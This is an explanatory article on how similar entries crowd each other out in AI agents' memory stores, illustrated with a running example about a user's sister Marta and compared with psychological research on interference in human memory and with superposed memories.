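# Interference between similar memories in AI agents that retrieve from a store

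## How an agent stores and retrieves memories, and how similar ones interfere

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks, often over many sessions. The model keeps nothing between sessions and works only from its training and the text in its prompt. Developers therefore give many agents a memory store, a collection of text entries outside the model that the agent adds to as it works and searches later. The store may grow to thousands of entries, but only a few go into any one prompt, so a search program has to pick the ones that best match the current question.

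That choice can go wrong even when the store holds the right answer. People repeat themselves, change jobs and addresses, and know several people with the same first name, so a store that records all this fills up with similar entries. The target entry is the one with the right answer to the current question. A competing entry, or competitor, matches the question well but would give a wrong answer. Psychologists first used the term "interference" for human forgetting. In an agent, it means failing to retrieve or use the target because of its competitors.

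For example, a user asks an assistant where their sister Marta lives. Marta lived in Lisbon for years, and the user mentioned this several times, but she moved to Porto in May.

### From a conversation to an entry

Suppose the user mentions Marta's move in passing. Mem0, an open-source memory layer that sits between an application and its language model, turns such messages into short statements. For example, "I prefer aisle seats" becomes "User prefers aisle seats", and the news about Marta might become "Marta moved to Porto in May".

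According to Mem0's *Open Source* migration guide, the software first looks up ten related entries in the store and passes them, with the new messages, to a language model. The model extracts every distinct new fact in a single call. The software then computes an embedding for each fact (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), discards exact copies, writes the rest to the store, and links entries that mention the same person, place or organisation.

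The ten related entries are meant to help the model avoid saving a fact twice. After that, the system checks for repeats only by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from the text. "Marta lives in Lisbon" and "Marta is living in Lisbon" have different hashes, so if the model extracts both, the system stores both.

This path does not remove facts that have stopped being true. Mem0 used to make a second model call to decide whether to add, update or delete entries, but the algorithm it introduced in April 2026 only adds them. It stores the new fact beside the old one and, according to the guide, relies on ranking to put the current one first. An application can still update or delete an entry with an explicit command. The company reports that the new release raised its score on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, from 71.4 to 91.6. The release also changed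 retrieval, so the gain does not measure the effect of add-only storage alone.

ChatGPT's original saved memories, from 2024, were a list of separate items that the model wrote during a chat, usually after a strong cue such as "remember". These items tended to go stale, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the 2026 announcement of their successor. In the new system, a background process rewrites stored memories, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" changes to the past tense after the trip. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes the result as a broader summary that the system keeps updating. ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, files and connected apps, but it does not search the user's history for every response.

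Claude saves separate topics while the user chats, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. It searches past conversations by retrieval-augmented generation, which means fetching texts and putting them in the prompt. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, which is for developers, does not rank memories by similarity. Claude lists a directory of memory files, opens the ones it wants, and can replace an old line with a new one. Anthropic's coding agent likewise keeps its own notes alongside instruction files that the user writes, as *How Claude remembers your project* explains. The Agentic AI Foundation's overview *Agent memory* warns that a memory file gradually collects old decisions and duplicated facts next to current guidance.

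### From a question to a prompt

LangChain's *Stores*, the documentation for memory in the agent framework LangGraph, gives an example of how an agent reads from a store that it searches by score. The program uses the user's latest message as its query, retrieves three entries, joins their texts with line breaks and makes them available for the next model call. The answering model, which reads those entries and writes the reply, receives nothing else from the store.

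Most of these systems rank by dense retrieval, which compares embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a list of perhaps 1,500 or 4,000 numbers, and its training pushes texts with related meanings towards vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a question vector q and an entry vector m,

cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (‖q‖ ‖m‖),

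where the numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and the denominator divides out the lengths of the vectors. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The formula takes one entry at a time. It has no term for the entry's date, or for whether another entry has already supplied the same information. Entries that resemble each other tend to get similar scores, for reasons that lie in how embedding models work.

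Lexical retrieval is older and counts shared words, usually with the BM25 formula. Each word of the question that occurs in an entry adds

idf × f / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L))

to that entry's score. Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the entry, and L is the entry's length divided by the average length. The factor idf is larger for words that few entries contain. The constant k₁ controls how quickly further occurrences of a word stop adding to the score, and b controls how much a long entry loses for its length. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents*, an experimental study of exactly this kind of failure, set k₁ to 1.5 and b to 0.75, which are typical values. BM25 is good at names, codes and other exact strings, but it cannot tell that "moved to" answers a question about where somebody lives.

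Hybrid retrieval combines embedding search and keyword search. OpenSearch, an open-source search engine, rescales both sets of scores to a common range and takes a weighted average (*Hybrid Search Agentic Memory API*). A common alternative, reciprocal rank fusion, ignores the scores and adds up 1/(60 + rank) for each entry across the two lists. In Mem0, the keyword score can reorder the entries that the embedding search finds but cannot add any that it missed.

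However the entries are scored, the last step is top-k retrieval, which returns only the k entries with the highest scores. Mem0 lowered its default k from 100 to 20 in the new release, LangChain's default is 10, and Ding and colleagues used 3 in their experiments. Target recall at k is the share of questions for which the target is among the k returned entries.

### Where does Marta live?

Suppose the assistant's store holds six entries about people called Marta, and k is 3. The cosine scores in the table are invented for illustration. The BM25 scores come from applying the formula above to these six entries alone, counting "lives" and "living" as forms of "live". The hybrid score is the average of the two scores after each is rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

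| Entry | Cosine | BM25 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta lives in Lisbon | 0.84 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Marta is living in Lisbon | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| Marta lives in Lisbon, Portugal | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| Marta Alves, the accountant, lives in Braga | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Marta moved to Porto in May (target) | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Marta likes hiking | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

With dense retrieval, entries about Lisbon fill all three places in the prompt. The answering model reads three statements that agree and no mention of Porto, so it answers "Lisbon". The correct entry is still intact in the store, but it ranks fifth, and its score is 0.03 too low for it to be included in the prompt. This is crowding out, in which competing entries fill the limited places and the target is not retrieved.

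Switching to BM25 makes the ranking worse. All four wrong answers contain the word "live" from the question, and the target doesn't. The target shares only the name with the question, and every entry contains the name. It drops below the hiking entry because that entry is shorter. Averaging the two scores leaves the target fifth. If the user had asked "Where did Marta move to?", BM25 would have ranked Porto first. The ranking depends on how the question is worded, not on which entry is current.

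Raising k to 5 would retrieve the target and all four of its competitors. The answering model would then have three memories for Lisbon, one for Braga and one for Porto, and would have to choose which to use.

### How a competing entry relates to the target

The entries that beat Porto do so for different reasons, and the reasons call for different repairs.

The second and third Lisbon entries are near-duplicates of a wrong entry. They add no information, but they take up two of the three places. With only one Lisbon entry, those two places would have been open to the target.

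Lisbon is also a superseded value, because Porto has replaced it as Marta's home city. Database designers might call her home city a slot, meaning one property of one person or thing that has a single current value. The old entry was true when the assistant saved it, and nothing in its text shows that it has expired. Merging the three Lisbon entries into one would free two places but still leave Lisbon at the top. Retiring Lisbon as outdated would deal with all three entries if the system recognised them as values of the same slot.

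Neither repair changes the entry for the accountant, Marta Alves. The entry is accurate and up to date, and she does live in Braga, but she is not the user's sister. The two are confusable entities, and an assistant that answers "Braga" for the sister commits misattribution, the use of a fact that belongs to a different entity. Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, describe both stale and misattributed memories using a colleague called Alex Chen. An assistant that helps write a message about the daily meeting with Alex may retrieve 9:30 after the meeting has moved to 10:45, or it may retrieve the meeting time of another Alex.

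The last group is entries on the same topic that don't contain the answer. "Marta likes hiking" is about the right person but scores too low to matter. "Marta spent August in Faro" would be more likely to interfere, since it names a place and could easily outscore the target. Even less closely related entries can interfere if there are enough of them. When Ding and colleagues added eight entries about other people or other properties to each of their test stores, dense retrieval returned the target in the top three in 82% of cases, while BM25 still returned it every time.

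### Three ways to fail

Ding and colleagues also show at which step the failure happens. They took 50 travel-planning cases in which a stored preference had changed, kept the question and the target fixed, and added eight entries of one kind at a time. A search returned three entries, and a language model answered from those.

In the simplest failure, the search does not return the target, as with Porto at k = 3. BM25 failed this way when the eight added entries gave competing values for the same slot. It returned competitors instead of the target in 33 of the 50 cases. The model answered correctly in all 17 others, so the whole loss in accuracy came from the search.

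A second possibility is that retrieval returns the target along with its competitors, as it would return Porto at k = 5. This creates a risk of error, but the model may still choose correctly. With eight harmless entries added, BM25 returned the target and an outdated competitor together in all 50 cases, and the model answered 42 of them correctly. This situation is common wherever old values stay searchable. Deng and Sinchaisri built a store that did not retire replaced values and found an outdated value in 70.3% of 1,200 prompts, usually alongside the current one. They point out that when the model picks the right value, checking only its final answer cannot reveal that the prompt also contained an outdated one.

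Finally, the search may return the target and the model may fail to use it, answering "Lisbon" with Porto in plain view. Ding and colleagues separate this from the loss in retrieval by writing the rate of correct answers as a product:

P(correct) = P(target returned) × P(correct, given that the target was returned).

The formula relies on the scoring rule that an answer counts as wrong whenever the target was missing, even if the model guessed correctly. For dense retrieval with eight competing values, the first factor was 0.54 and the second 0.741, which gives 0.40. The target never reached the model in 23 of the 50 cases, and in another 7 it did but the model answered wrongly. All seven of those prompts also contained a competitor. The second factor is a poor basis for comparing search methods, since each method is scored only on the cases where it found the target. BM25 scores 1.0 on the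 17 cases where it did so, but it answers fewer of the 50 questions correctly than dense retrieval does.

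## Interference in human memory, and the comparison with machine retrieval

Psychologists have studied interference since the 1890s and distinguish two kinds by direction. In proactive interference, older memories disrupt recall of newer ones, as when someone who has long known that Marta lives in Lisbon cannot recall that she has moved to Porto. In retroactive interference, newer memories disrupt recall of older ones, as when the same person, after years of visits to Porto, can no longer remember her old street in Lisbon. Cosine similarity ignores an entry's age, so it favours neither older nor newer entries. Human memory depends on timing, which limits how far the classic experiments apply to agents.

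### Learning one list after another

The usual experiment has two lists of word pairs. As *Test delay and change awareness moderate retroactive and proactive memory effects* explains, participants might learn "knee–bone" in the first list and "knee–bend" in the second, along with control pairs whose cue words occur in only one list. Later they see "knee" and try to recall the answer from one of the lists. Asking for "bone" measures retroactive interference, and asking for "bend" measures proactive interference. In both cases, interference is how much worse people do than on the control pairs. The design resembles a slot with a superseded value, because one cue has two answers from different times.

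Georg Müller and Alfons Pilzecker first demonstrated retroactive interference in 1900, without relying on shared cues. *The Psychology and Neuroscience of Forgetting* (Wixted, 2004) describes one of their experiments, in which people studied six pairs of syllables and then a second list, either 17 seconds or 6 minutes later. On a test an hour and a half later, the second list had harmed recall of the first only when the gap between them was 17 seconds. Müller and Pilzecker concluded that a new memory takes some minutes to settle, a process psychologists call consolidation, and that mental effort during those minutes disrupts it.

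Later work supports the effect of timing, though its explanation is still in dispute. In *The temporal gradient of retroactive interference*, Quevedo Pütter and Erdfelder repeated a modern version of the experiment online. Their results, pooled with those of the original, again showed more interference after shorter gaps. The reason may simply be that two lists learned close together are harder to tell apart. Rest also seems to protect new memories. *Should we all just take 10?*, a meta-analysis, describes a small study by Cowan and colleagues in which six patients with amnesia and six other people heard word lists or stories. Both groups remembered more after resting in a dark room than after taking psychological tests, whether the interval lasted ten minutes or an hour.

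In an agent's memory store, by contrast, text saved 17 seconds ago is as complete as text saved last year, and saving another entry does not damage it. The closer parallel to retrieval from a store is competition between two answers to one cue. *Does retrieving a memory insulate it against memory inhibition?* reports two experiments in which people recalled first-list answers less well the more they practised new answers to the same cues. Learning the first list to 100% correct, rather than practising it once, gave no measurable protection.

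Benton Underwood made the case for proactive interference in 1957 by comparing published studies. In each study, people learned a list, usually of nonsense syllables, until they could recall it perfectly once, and were tested a day later. People forgot 20% of the list in some studies and nearly 80% in others, although the materials and the students were much alike. Underwood found that nearly all of this variation was associated with the number of lists people had already learned in the laboratory. Those who had learned many earlier lists forgot far more of the last one.

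The finding has a limit, because Underwood counted only studies in which people had crammed the earlier lists. When he and Ekstrand later spread that learning over four days, the interference disappeared. Spacing doesn't reduce interference in embedding search, which gives three identical entries about Lisbon the same score whether the user mentioned the city three times in one evening or once a year for three years.

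Wixted goes further and argues that competition for a shared cue explains little of everyday human forgetting, most of which he attributes to disrupted consolidation. If he is right, the laboratory work on shared cues applies better to an agent's memory store than to everyday forgetting in people.

Proactive interference also depends on how recent the older memories are. In *Familiarity influences on proactive interference in verbal memory*, Mercer showed people eight items per trial and then asked whether a test item was among them. They made more errors when the test item came from the previous trial than when it came from an earlier one.

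Interference also does not always build up. In a 2009 study, Oberauer and Vockenberg had people hold several letters or patterns in mind, each at its own place on a screen, and replace them with new ones up to 20 times. People took in an item faster when it returned to its former place than when it appeared elsewhere, which shows that the old contents left traces. Yet, with one exception, later replacements took no longer than early ones, and recall of the final items did not get worse. By contrast, a store that only adds entries still holds 20 old values after 20 replacements, and the search has to rank them all. The study tested working memory, which holds a few items for seconds, so it is weak evidence about how people remember addresses they learned over years.

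### Too many memories for one cue

In 1975 Olga and Michael Watkins explained much of this by cue overload, which means that a cue is less likely to bring back any particular memory the more memories it leads to. They applied the idea to a task in which people see a few items, do something distracting for some seconds and then try to recall the items. In a 1962 experiment of this type by Keppel and Underwood, recall after longer delays settled at 99% on the first trial, but at only 58% by the third. Delos Wickens found that recall recovers when the items switch to a new category. Cue overload accounts for both results, because a cue such as "the animals I have just seen" covers more items with every trial, until a switch to vegetables provides a new cue that covers only the latest items.

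Overload therefore depends on the cue as well as on what is in memory. Search results depend on the query in the same way. BM25 would have ranked Porto first if the query had asked where Marta moved instead of where she lives.

Anderson (1983), in *Retrieval of Information from Long-Term Memory*, describes an experiment, first published in 1974, that measured how interference changes with each additional fact. People memorised 26 sentences such as "A lawyer is in the park". Each person and each location occurred in one, two or three of the sentences, a number called the fan. Participants practised until they could answer questions such as "Where are the lawyers?" without a mistake. Then they saw sentences on a screen and pressed a key to show whether they had studied each one. The false sentences combined studied people with studied places in new ways, so participants could not identify them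 by the words alone.

People took 1.11 seconds to recognise a true sentence when the person and the place each had a fan of 1, and 1.36 seconds when both had a fan of 3. This slowing is the fan effect. People made few errors, and Anderson attributes these to haste, since participants usually corrected themselves at once. The effect in its original form concerns speed rather than accuracy, because people who have learned the facts thoroughly still find the right one.

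The number of facts mattered less than how often participants had practised each one. In a later experiment, Anderson had participants study sentences that gave two facts about some people and four about others. When a fact received half of all the practice on its person, participants recognised it about equally fast in both conditions. They recognised facts with a small share of the practice much more slowly. Repetition strengthens a single memory in a person, but in Marta's case it added more entries about Lisbon to the store.

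Experts usually aren't the slowest to answer questions about their own field, as they would be if every new fact slowed recall of the others. In a 1975 study, participants took 2.16 seconds to confirm that Ted Kennedy was a senator and 2.50 seconds for the less famous Birch Bayh, although they presumably knew far more about Kennedy. Anderson's explanation is that practice reduces the fan effect, and that people can sometimes judge whether a statement fits what they know instead of searching for the exact fact. Practice doesn't improve an ordinary search index, because retrieving the entry about Porto a hundred times doesn't change its cosine score.

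People remember pictures fairly accurately even when they have seen many similar ones. Konkle and colleagues (2010) showed people 2,800 pictures of objects, with up to 16 from a single category, and then asked which of two pictures from the same category they had seen. Accuracy was 82% for categories with 16 pictures, where guessing would give 50%. It fell as the number of pictures in a category grew, but it fell less when the objects were of clearly different kinds. How different the objects looked did not predict the interference.

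### Two formulas for competition

Anderson explains the fan effect by spreading activation. Seeing "lawyer" activates everything a person knows about lawyers, but the supply is limited, so each fact gets less when there are more of them. ACT-R's *Unit 5* (2005), a tutorial for a computer model of human thinking, puts this into a formula. The strength of the association from a cue j to a memory i is

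S_ji = S − ln(fan_j),

where S is a constant and ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of the fan lowers the strength by the same amount, about 0.69. The activation A of a memory is the weighted sum of the strengths from all the cues, plus a base level that is zero here. Retrieving it takes F × e^(−A) seconds, where F is another constant.

The tutorial sets S to 1.6 and F to 0.63. It also counts each concept as linked to itself, so a fan of 1 enters the formula as 2. When a sentence's person and place occur in no other sentence, each cue has a strength of 1.6 − ln 2 = 0.907. Each of the two cues gets half the weight, so A is also 0.907 and retrieval takes 0.63 × e^(−0.907) = 0.254 seconds. Reading the sentence and pressing the key add 0.83 seconds, so the model gives a total of 1.084 seconds, and people took 1.111. For "A hippie is in the bank", with three facts about hippies and two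 about the bank, the model gives 1.271 seconds and people took 1.222.

In the hippie example, the cue "hippie" gives each of the three hippie sentences an activation of 0.107. The second cue, "bank", adds 0.251 to the correct sentence only, so that sentence has the highest activation. With "hippie" as the only cue, all three would have the same activation.

SAM, short for "search of associative memory", is a model that Raaijmakers and Shiffrin published in 1981. It applies the competition to the chance of success. In its simplest form, the probability of recalling item i is its strength divided by the sum of all strengths:

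P(i) = s_i / (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n).

A target of strength 2 with one rival of strength 1 has a probability of 2/(2 + 1) = 0.67. With four such rivals it falls to 2/(2 + 4) = 0.33, although the target is as strong as before and still twice as strong as any of them. (The full model lets a person search several times, and treats finding a memory and recovering its content as separate steps.)

Top-k retrieval instead returns the k memories with the highest scores. If the strengths were search scores, the target would always come first, whether it had four rivals or four thousand. But if three rivals scored 2.01, a search with k = 3 would never return the target, while the ratio rule would still give it a chance of 0.25. For any one question, the search either finds the target or doesn't. A gradual decline appears only in the average over many questions, because each added rival might outscore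 the target.

The ratio rule also does not easily explain retrieval-induced forgetting, a human result from 1994. Michael Anderson (not the Anderson of the fan effect), Robert Bjork and Elizabeth Bjork had people study pairs such as "metal–iron" and "metal–silver" and then practise some of them from hints like "metal–ir". In a 2011 experiment with this design, Goodmon and Anderson found that people later recalled 81% of the practised words. Practising "iron" made "silver" harder to recall, as people remembered only 55% of the unpractised words from practised categories, compared with 68% of the words from categories they had not practised.

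The ratio rule predicts this, since a stronger "iron" takes a larger share of the total. It also predicts the same loss when people merely read "metal–iron" again, but in several experiments rereading did not impair recall of "silver". Many psychologists therefore think the brain suppresses "silver" while it looks for "iron", though others still attribute the loss to competition. Plain top-k retrieval has no such side effect, because reading one entry does not change the others.

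### How the hippocampus keeps similar memories apart

Both formulas take the overlap between memories as given. The hippocampus, a brain region people need to form new memories, seems to reduce this overlap when it stores them. Neuroscientists call this pattern separation.

The leading account places pattern separation in the dentate gyrus, a region at the entrance to the hippocampus that has a great many cells, only a few of which fire at a time. The region may convert nearly identical patterns of activity from two similar experiences into quite different ones. In an idealised case where each experience activated a random 1% of the cells, any two experiences would share only about 1% of their active cells, however alike they were. A neighbouring region, CA3, is thought to perform the reverse process, pattern completion, which restores a whole memory from part of it.

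Studies of both people and animals support this. In 2008 Bakker and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at pictures of everyday objects, some new, some repeated and some slightly different from an earlier picture. In the dentate gyrus and CA3, which the scans could not separate, the response to a slightly different picture was like the response to a new one. In another part of the hippocampus, it was more like the response to a repeat. McHugh and colleagues (2007) bred mice whose dentate gyrus cells lacked a receptor that those cells need for learning. The mice learned to fear a box in which they had received a shock, but they had trouble telling it from a similar box.

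Neither experiment tested recall of competing facts, so we can only infer that pattern separation helps someone remember the right Marta. Embedding models are trained to do the opposite of pattern separation, by giving texts with similar meanings similar vectors.

### People against three search programs

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Interference Gap*, compared human and machine retrieval directly. They recruited 120 people online and analysed data from the 112 who passed attention checks. Participants read 60 sentences such as "The lawyer is in the park" for five seconds each, with fans of 1, 2 or 4. After two minutes of arithmetic, they judged 120 sentences as old or new and rated their confidence. The new sentences were recombinations of the old ones, as in Anderson's experiment. Unlike Anderson's participants, these had not first memorised the sentences perfectly, so the fan could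 affect their accuracy as well as their speed.

Guo and colleagues had three programs search the same kind of sentence. DPR (Dense Passage Retrieval), from 2020, compares one vector for the query with one vector for each text. ColBERTv2 compares parts of the query with parts of the text. HippoRAG, which is modeled on the hippocampus, links the people and things in its texts in a graph and spreads scores along the links. They tested each program on 200 names at each fan of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and counted a trial as correct when the program ranked the target sentence first.

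Human accuracy fell from 91.2% at fan 1 to 82.4% at fan 2 and 71.8% at fan 4. DPR started higher, at 94.1%, but fell to 76.3% at fan 2, 58.2% at fan 4 and 44.7% at fan 8. There were no human results for fan 8.

To put people and programs on one scale, Guo and colleagues used signal detection theory, which treats retrieval as telling a signal from noise. Each stored sentence produces a match with the cue that varies at random around an average. The measure d′ is the distance between the target's average and the competitors' average, in units of that random variation. A larger d′ makes the target easier to pick out. The fan lowers it according to

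d′(f) = d′(1) − a × ln f,

where f is the fan and the slope a measures sensitivity to interference. The logarithm comes from ACT-R. A separate parameter measures the harm done by a growing number of similar competitors.

| | Slope a (95% interval) | Sensitivity to number of competitors (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.41 (0.35–0.47) | 0.021 (0.013–0.029) |
| HippoRAG | 0.44 (0.37–0.51) | 0.024 (0.014–0.034) |
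| ColBERTv2 | 0.53 (0.45–0.61) | 0.043 (0.031–0.055) |
| DPR | 0.67 (0.58–0.76) | 0.058 (0.044–0.072) |

Only DPR's slope is clearly worse than the human one. The intervals for HippoRAG and ColBERTv2 overlap the human interval, so Guo and colleagues claim no human advantage over those two. They also report that when the competitors were very different from the target, people accepted a wrong sentence 8.2% of the time and DPR 12.4%. With close competitors, the rates rose to 23.1% for people and 41.3% for DPR.

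In a further test with lists of 20 items, people did best on the last item (84.7%) and DPR on the first (89.2%), and both did worst in the middle. These position effects have little bearing on a store of separate entries, because each entry has its own vector and no position in a list.

### Checking the comparison

The largest problem is that people and programs received different cues. People saw a whole sentence, with the person and the place together, while the programs, according to Guo and colleagues, received only the person's name. If the lawyer occurs in four sentences, the query "lawyer" matches all four and doesn't identify the target. A program that always found the right person would still pick the right sentence only one time in four if the targets were chosen at random. Its accuracy at fans of 1, 2, 4 and 8 would be 100%, 50%, 25% and 12.5%.

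DPR did far better than that at every fan above 1. Either its queries contained more than the name or something else set the targets apart, but the paper doesn't explain which. DPR's four accuracy figures are also puzzling, because with 200 trials at each fan they should be multiples of half a percentage point, and none is. They may be averages over several runs, but the paper doesn't mention repeated runs.

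The chance of guessing correctly also differs between the two tasks. Someone who guesses between "old" and "new" is right half the time, whereas a program that guesses among four sentences about the right person is right a quarter of the time. At fan 4, the human score of 71.8% is 44% of the way from chance to a perfect score, and so is DPR's 58.2%. This correction is crude, but it removes the whole gap there. At fan 2, people still lead after the correction, by 65% to 53%.

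The fitted slope of 0.41 is also about half the slope in the human data. Guo and colleagues report d′ values for people of 2.84, 2.21 and 1.67 at fans of 1, 2 and 4. Dividing the total drop of 1.17 by ln 4 (1.386) gives a slope of 0.84. The equation's term for the number of competitors is too small to make up the difference. With the human setting of 0.021, even 40 perfect look-alikes would lower d′ by only 0.13.

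The paper converts d′ into accuracy with the rule P(correct) = Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For people this gives 92%, 87% and 80%, which is well above the observed accuracy at the higher fans. The mismatch may simply reflect a bias towards answering "old" or "new", which the rule assumes people don't have. The rule doesn't apply to DPR, because it is meant for yes-or-no judgements and DPR instead picks the sentence that ranks first. Taken literally, DPR's 44.7% would mean a negative d′, as if competitors typically matched the query better than the target did.

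So the study does not establish that people resist interference better than machines, or by how much. It is better evidence that accuracy falls as facts accumulate, which happened to both people and DPR, though they were tested under different conditions. The comparison between programs is also more reliable than the comparison with people, because the programs all had the same task. HippoRAG's interval lies entirely below DPR's. But HippoRAG differs from DPR in both its hippocampus-like index and its graph, so Guo and colleagues suggest testing a graph-based program with no link to neuroscience to find out which one helps.

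DPR also poorly represents current retrieval systems. It was six years old when the study appeared, and Guo and colleagues did not test newer embedding models or systems that rank the results a second time. They predict that training DPR on close but wrong matches would lower its slope by more than 0.10, and that a reduction of less than 0.05 would be evidence against their explanation.

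## Why similar entries compete in an embedding space

Each entry that an agent adds to its store is another chance for the target to lose its place. Suppose that each of n other entries outscores the target with probability 0.02, independently of the rest. With k = 3, the target stays in the results if no more than two entries beat it. The binomial formula gives the probability that exactly j of them do:

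P(j) = C(n, j) × 0.02^j × 0.98^(n − j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j entries from n. The target's chance is the sum for j = 0, 1 and 2.

| Entries that outscore the target | n = 50 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.364 | 0.018 |
| One | 0.372 | 0.072 |
| Two | 0.186 | 0.146 |
| Target in the top three | 0.92 | 0.24 |

For the same question and target, an average of one entry outranks the target in the smaller store and four do in the larger one. With 1,000 entries, the target's chance of being retrieved is below one in a million.

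Real entries that resemble each other score above or below the target together, so they are not independent. Suppose the 200 entries consist of four groups of 50 copies, and each group outscores the target with probability 0.02. The average number of higher-scoring entries is still four, but the target now ranks first with probability 0.98⁴ = 0.92. Failures are rarer than with independent entries but harder to repair, because a group that outscores the target takes 50 places, and raising k from 3 to 20 still doesn't retrieve the target.

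The probability that an entry outscores the target also depends on the question. For a question about Marta's address, an entry about hiking will almost never outscore the correct address, but another Marta's address often will. If half of all questions had no competitors and the probability was 0.04 for the other half, the target would be retrieved 51% of the time at n = 200. Store size is therefore a poor guide to interference unless one also knows how many entries lie close to the questions people ask.

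### Facts that share the same numbers

In the stores described so far, a new entry can outrank an old one but cannot damage it. Other kinds of memory are superposed, meaning that all facts share one set of numbers and each new fact changes them. A classic Hopfield network, from 1982, adds up all its patterns in the connections between simulated neurons, and its recall breaks down when it stores more than about 0.14 patterns per neuron. Fast weights are a more recent version, in which part of a neural network changes during use to store new facts.

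Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 that interference can be severe in a trained network. They taught a small network to add one to single digits and then to add two. After one round of training on adding two, it could no longer add one properly. They also had a network learn two lists with shared cues, as in the experiments with "knee–bone" and "knee–bend". People still got about 50% of the first list right after practicing the second, but the same practice left the network close to 0%. They called this catastrophic interference. It appeared when the network learned the lists one after the other, but not when it learned them mixed together. Later researchers traced it mainly to overlap in the connections that different facts rely on.

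The simplest superposed memory shows the mechanism in one equation, which Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *Attention Is Not Retention*, use to analyse fast weights. Each fact has a key vector k, for what the fact is about, and a value vector v, for the answer. The memory is a single matrix, M = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ. To look up fact j, the system multiplies the matrix by that fact's key:

M kⱼ = vⱼ (kⱼ · kⱼ) + Σ vᵢ (kᵢ · kⱼ), summing over all i other than j.

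The first term is the signal and the second is interference. If all keys have length 1, the signal has weight 1, and every other fact is added to the answer with a weight equal to the cosine similarity between its key and the target's.

Suppose the memory holds two facts, that the user's sister Marta lives in Porto and that Marta Alves lives in Braga, and their keys have a cosine of 0.8. Let the keys be (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and let Porto be (1, 0) and Braga (0, 1). The matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Multiplying it by the sister's key gives (1, 0.8), or one part Porto to 0.8 parts Braga, so Porto is still the closest match. But if a third Marta also lives in Braga, and her key has the same cosine of 0.8 with the sister's, the result is one part Porto to 1.6 parts Braga. The memory now returns Braga, and it contains no separate record of Porto that a better search could find.

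Similar keys cause this error only when the values also repeat, as Braga does here, or resemble each other, as embeddings of text usually do. If every fact had a different value, at right angles to all the others, the signal's weight of 1 would always exceed 0.8.

Zahn and colleagues stored the embeddings of 2,000 photographs in a vector store and in a superposed memory, then queried each with the exact vector of every image. The vector store found the right image every time, even though images of the same category had an average cosine similarity of 0.82. The superposed memory was right only once in 2,000 queries. A vector store can therefore retrieve perfectly from among very similar entries if the query's vector is identical to the target's. But an ordinary question's vector never exactly matches its answer's, so other entries can be closer to the question than the answer is.

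### Semantic density

Zahn and colleagues measure crowding by semantic density, the average cosine between all pairs of keys:

ρ = (1 / (N(N − 1))) × Σ cos(kᵢ, kⱼ), summing over all i ≠ j.

Three entries whose pairs have cosines of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 have a density of 0.6, the mean of the three cosines. On invented facts with a density of about 0.7, the superposed memory answered 40% of questions correctly with 5 facts, 20% with 10, 5% with 20 and 1.3% with 75. Each percentage amounts to one or two correct answers, however many facts the memory held, and the same holds in the tests with images. The memory was probably giving nearly the same answer to every question, because the differences between the values were too small relative to what they had in common. With a density of about 0.34, accuracy fell to half at around 20 facts.

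Vector search also loses accuracy when facts are dense, but more slowly. Zahn and colleagues turned laboratory measurements of wines into sentences such as "The pH of wine_00001 is 3.210". Embedding search found the right sentence 100% of the time with 10 facts, 87.7% with 100, 57.5% with 1,000 and 28% with 10,000. The average cosine between sentences about the same property was 0.96 throughout, so density alone cannot explain the decline.

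Because ρ is an average, it can also obscure small groups of similar entries. Ten statements about Lisbon in a store of 10,000 barely change ρ, yet they can fill a top-10 list. In another test, 16,309 facts from Wikipedia had a density of only about 0.10, and embedding search still ranked the right fact first in less than half of cases. That density also seems inconsistent with the paper's statement that real-world knowledge has a density of 0.3 to 0.7. These tests don't show whether density predicts decline in a working agent.

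In the Wikipedia test, Zahn and colleagues also compared storing the same facts as bare triples such as "France capital Paris", as the original sentences, or as both together, using 500 questions. Search ranked the right triple first for 45.7% of questions and in the top ten for 87.8%. The right entry came first for only 4.1% of questions with the original sentences and 33.3% with both together. A triple contains little besides the words that a question about it would use, whereas a sentence may also say that Paris is the country's most populous city.

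The elevenfold gap is probably larger than an agent's developer should expect. The questions came from templates, which suits triples, and the search used a small 384-dimensional embedding model. Many agents also store short statements like "User prefers aisle seats", which are closer to triples than to encyclopedia sentences. Zahn and colleagues suggest that the memory features of ChatGPT and Claude will lose facts in this way as they grow, but they did not test those features.

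Zahn and colleagues' comparison with modern Hopfield networks also calls for caution. These networks store patterns separately and mix them only when reading, giving each pattern a weight proportional to e^(β × cosine). Accuracy fell from 97% with 100 facts to below 1% with 16,309, which Zahn and colleagues take as evidence of a geometric limit. But they tested β only up to 8. If the target has a cosine of 0.9 with the question and every other fact has 0.1, then at β = 8 the target weighs e^6.4, or about 602 times as much as any other fact. It gets 86% of the total weight among 100 facts but under 4% among 16,309. At β = 20 it would get more than 99% even in the larger set. The collapse may therefore come from a β so low that the network mixes in too many patterns.

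### Theorems about forgetting

*The Price of Meaning* (Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest claim about vector search, that any memory organised by meaning must forget as it grows. Its theorems cover systems, such as cosine search, that score each entry by an inner product or by a quantity that rises and falls with it. All five researchers work at the company Sentra and declare financial interests in another company, Dynamis Labs.

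Around each question is a region in which any entry would outscore the target. The share of all entries that fall in this region is called the competitor mass. If the share of entries within a distance r of any point is roughly proportional to r^d, where d is the local dimension (the number of independent directions in which neighbouring texts differ), then the competitor mass is never zero, however small the region.

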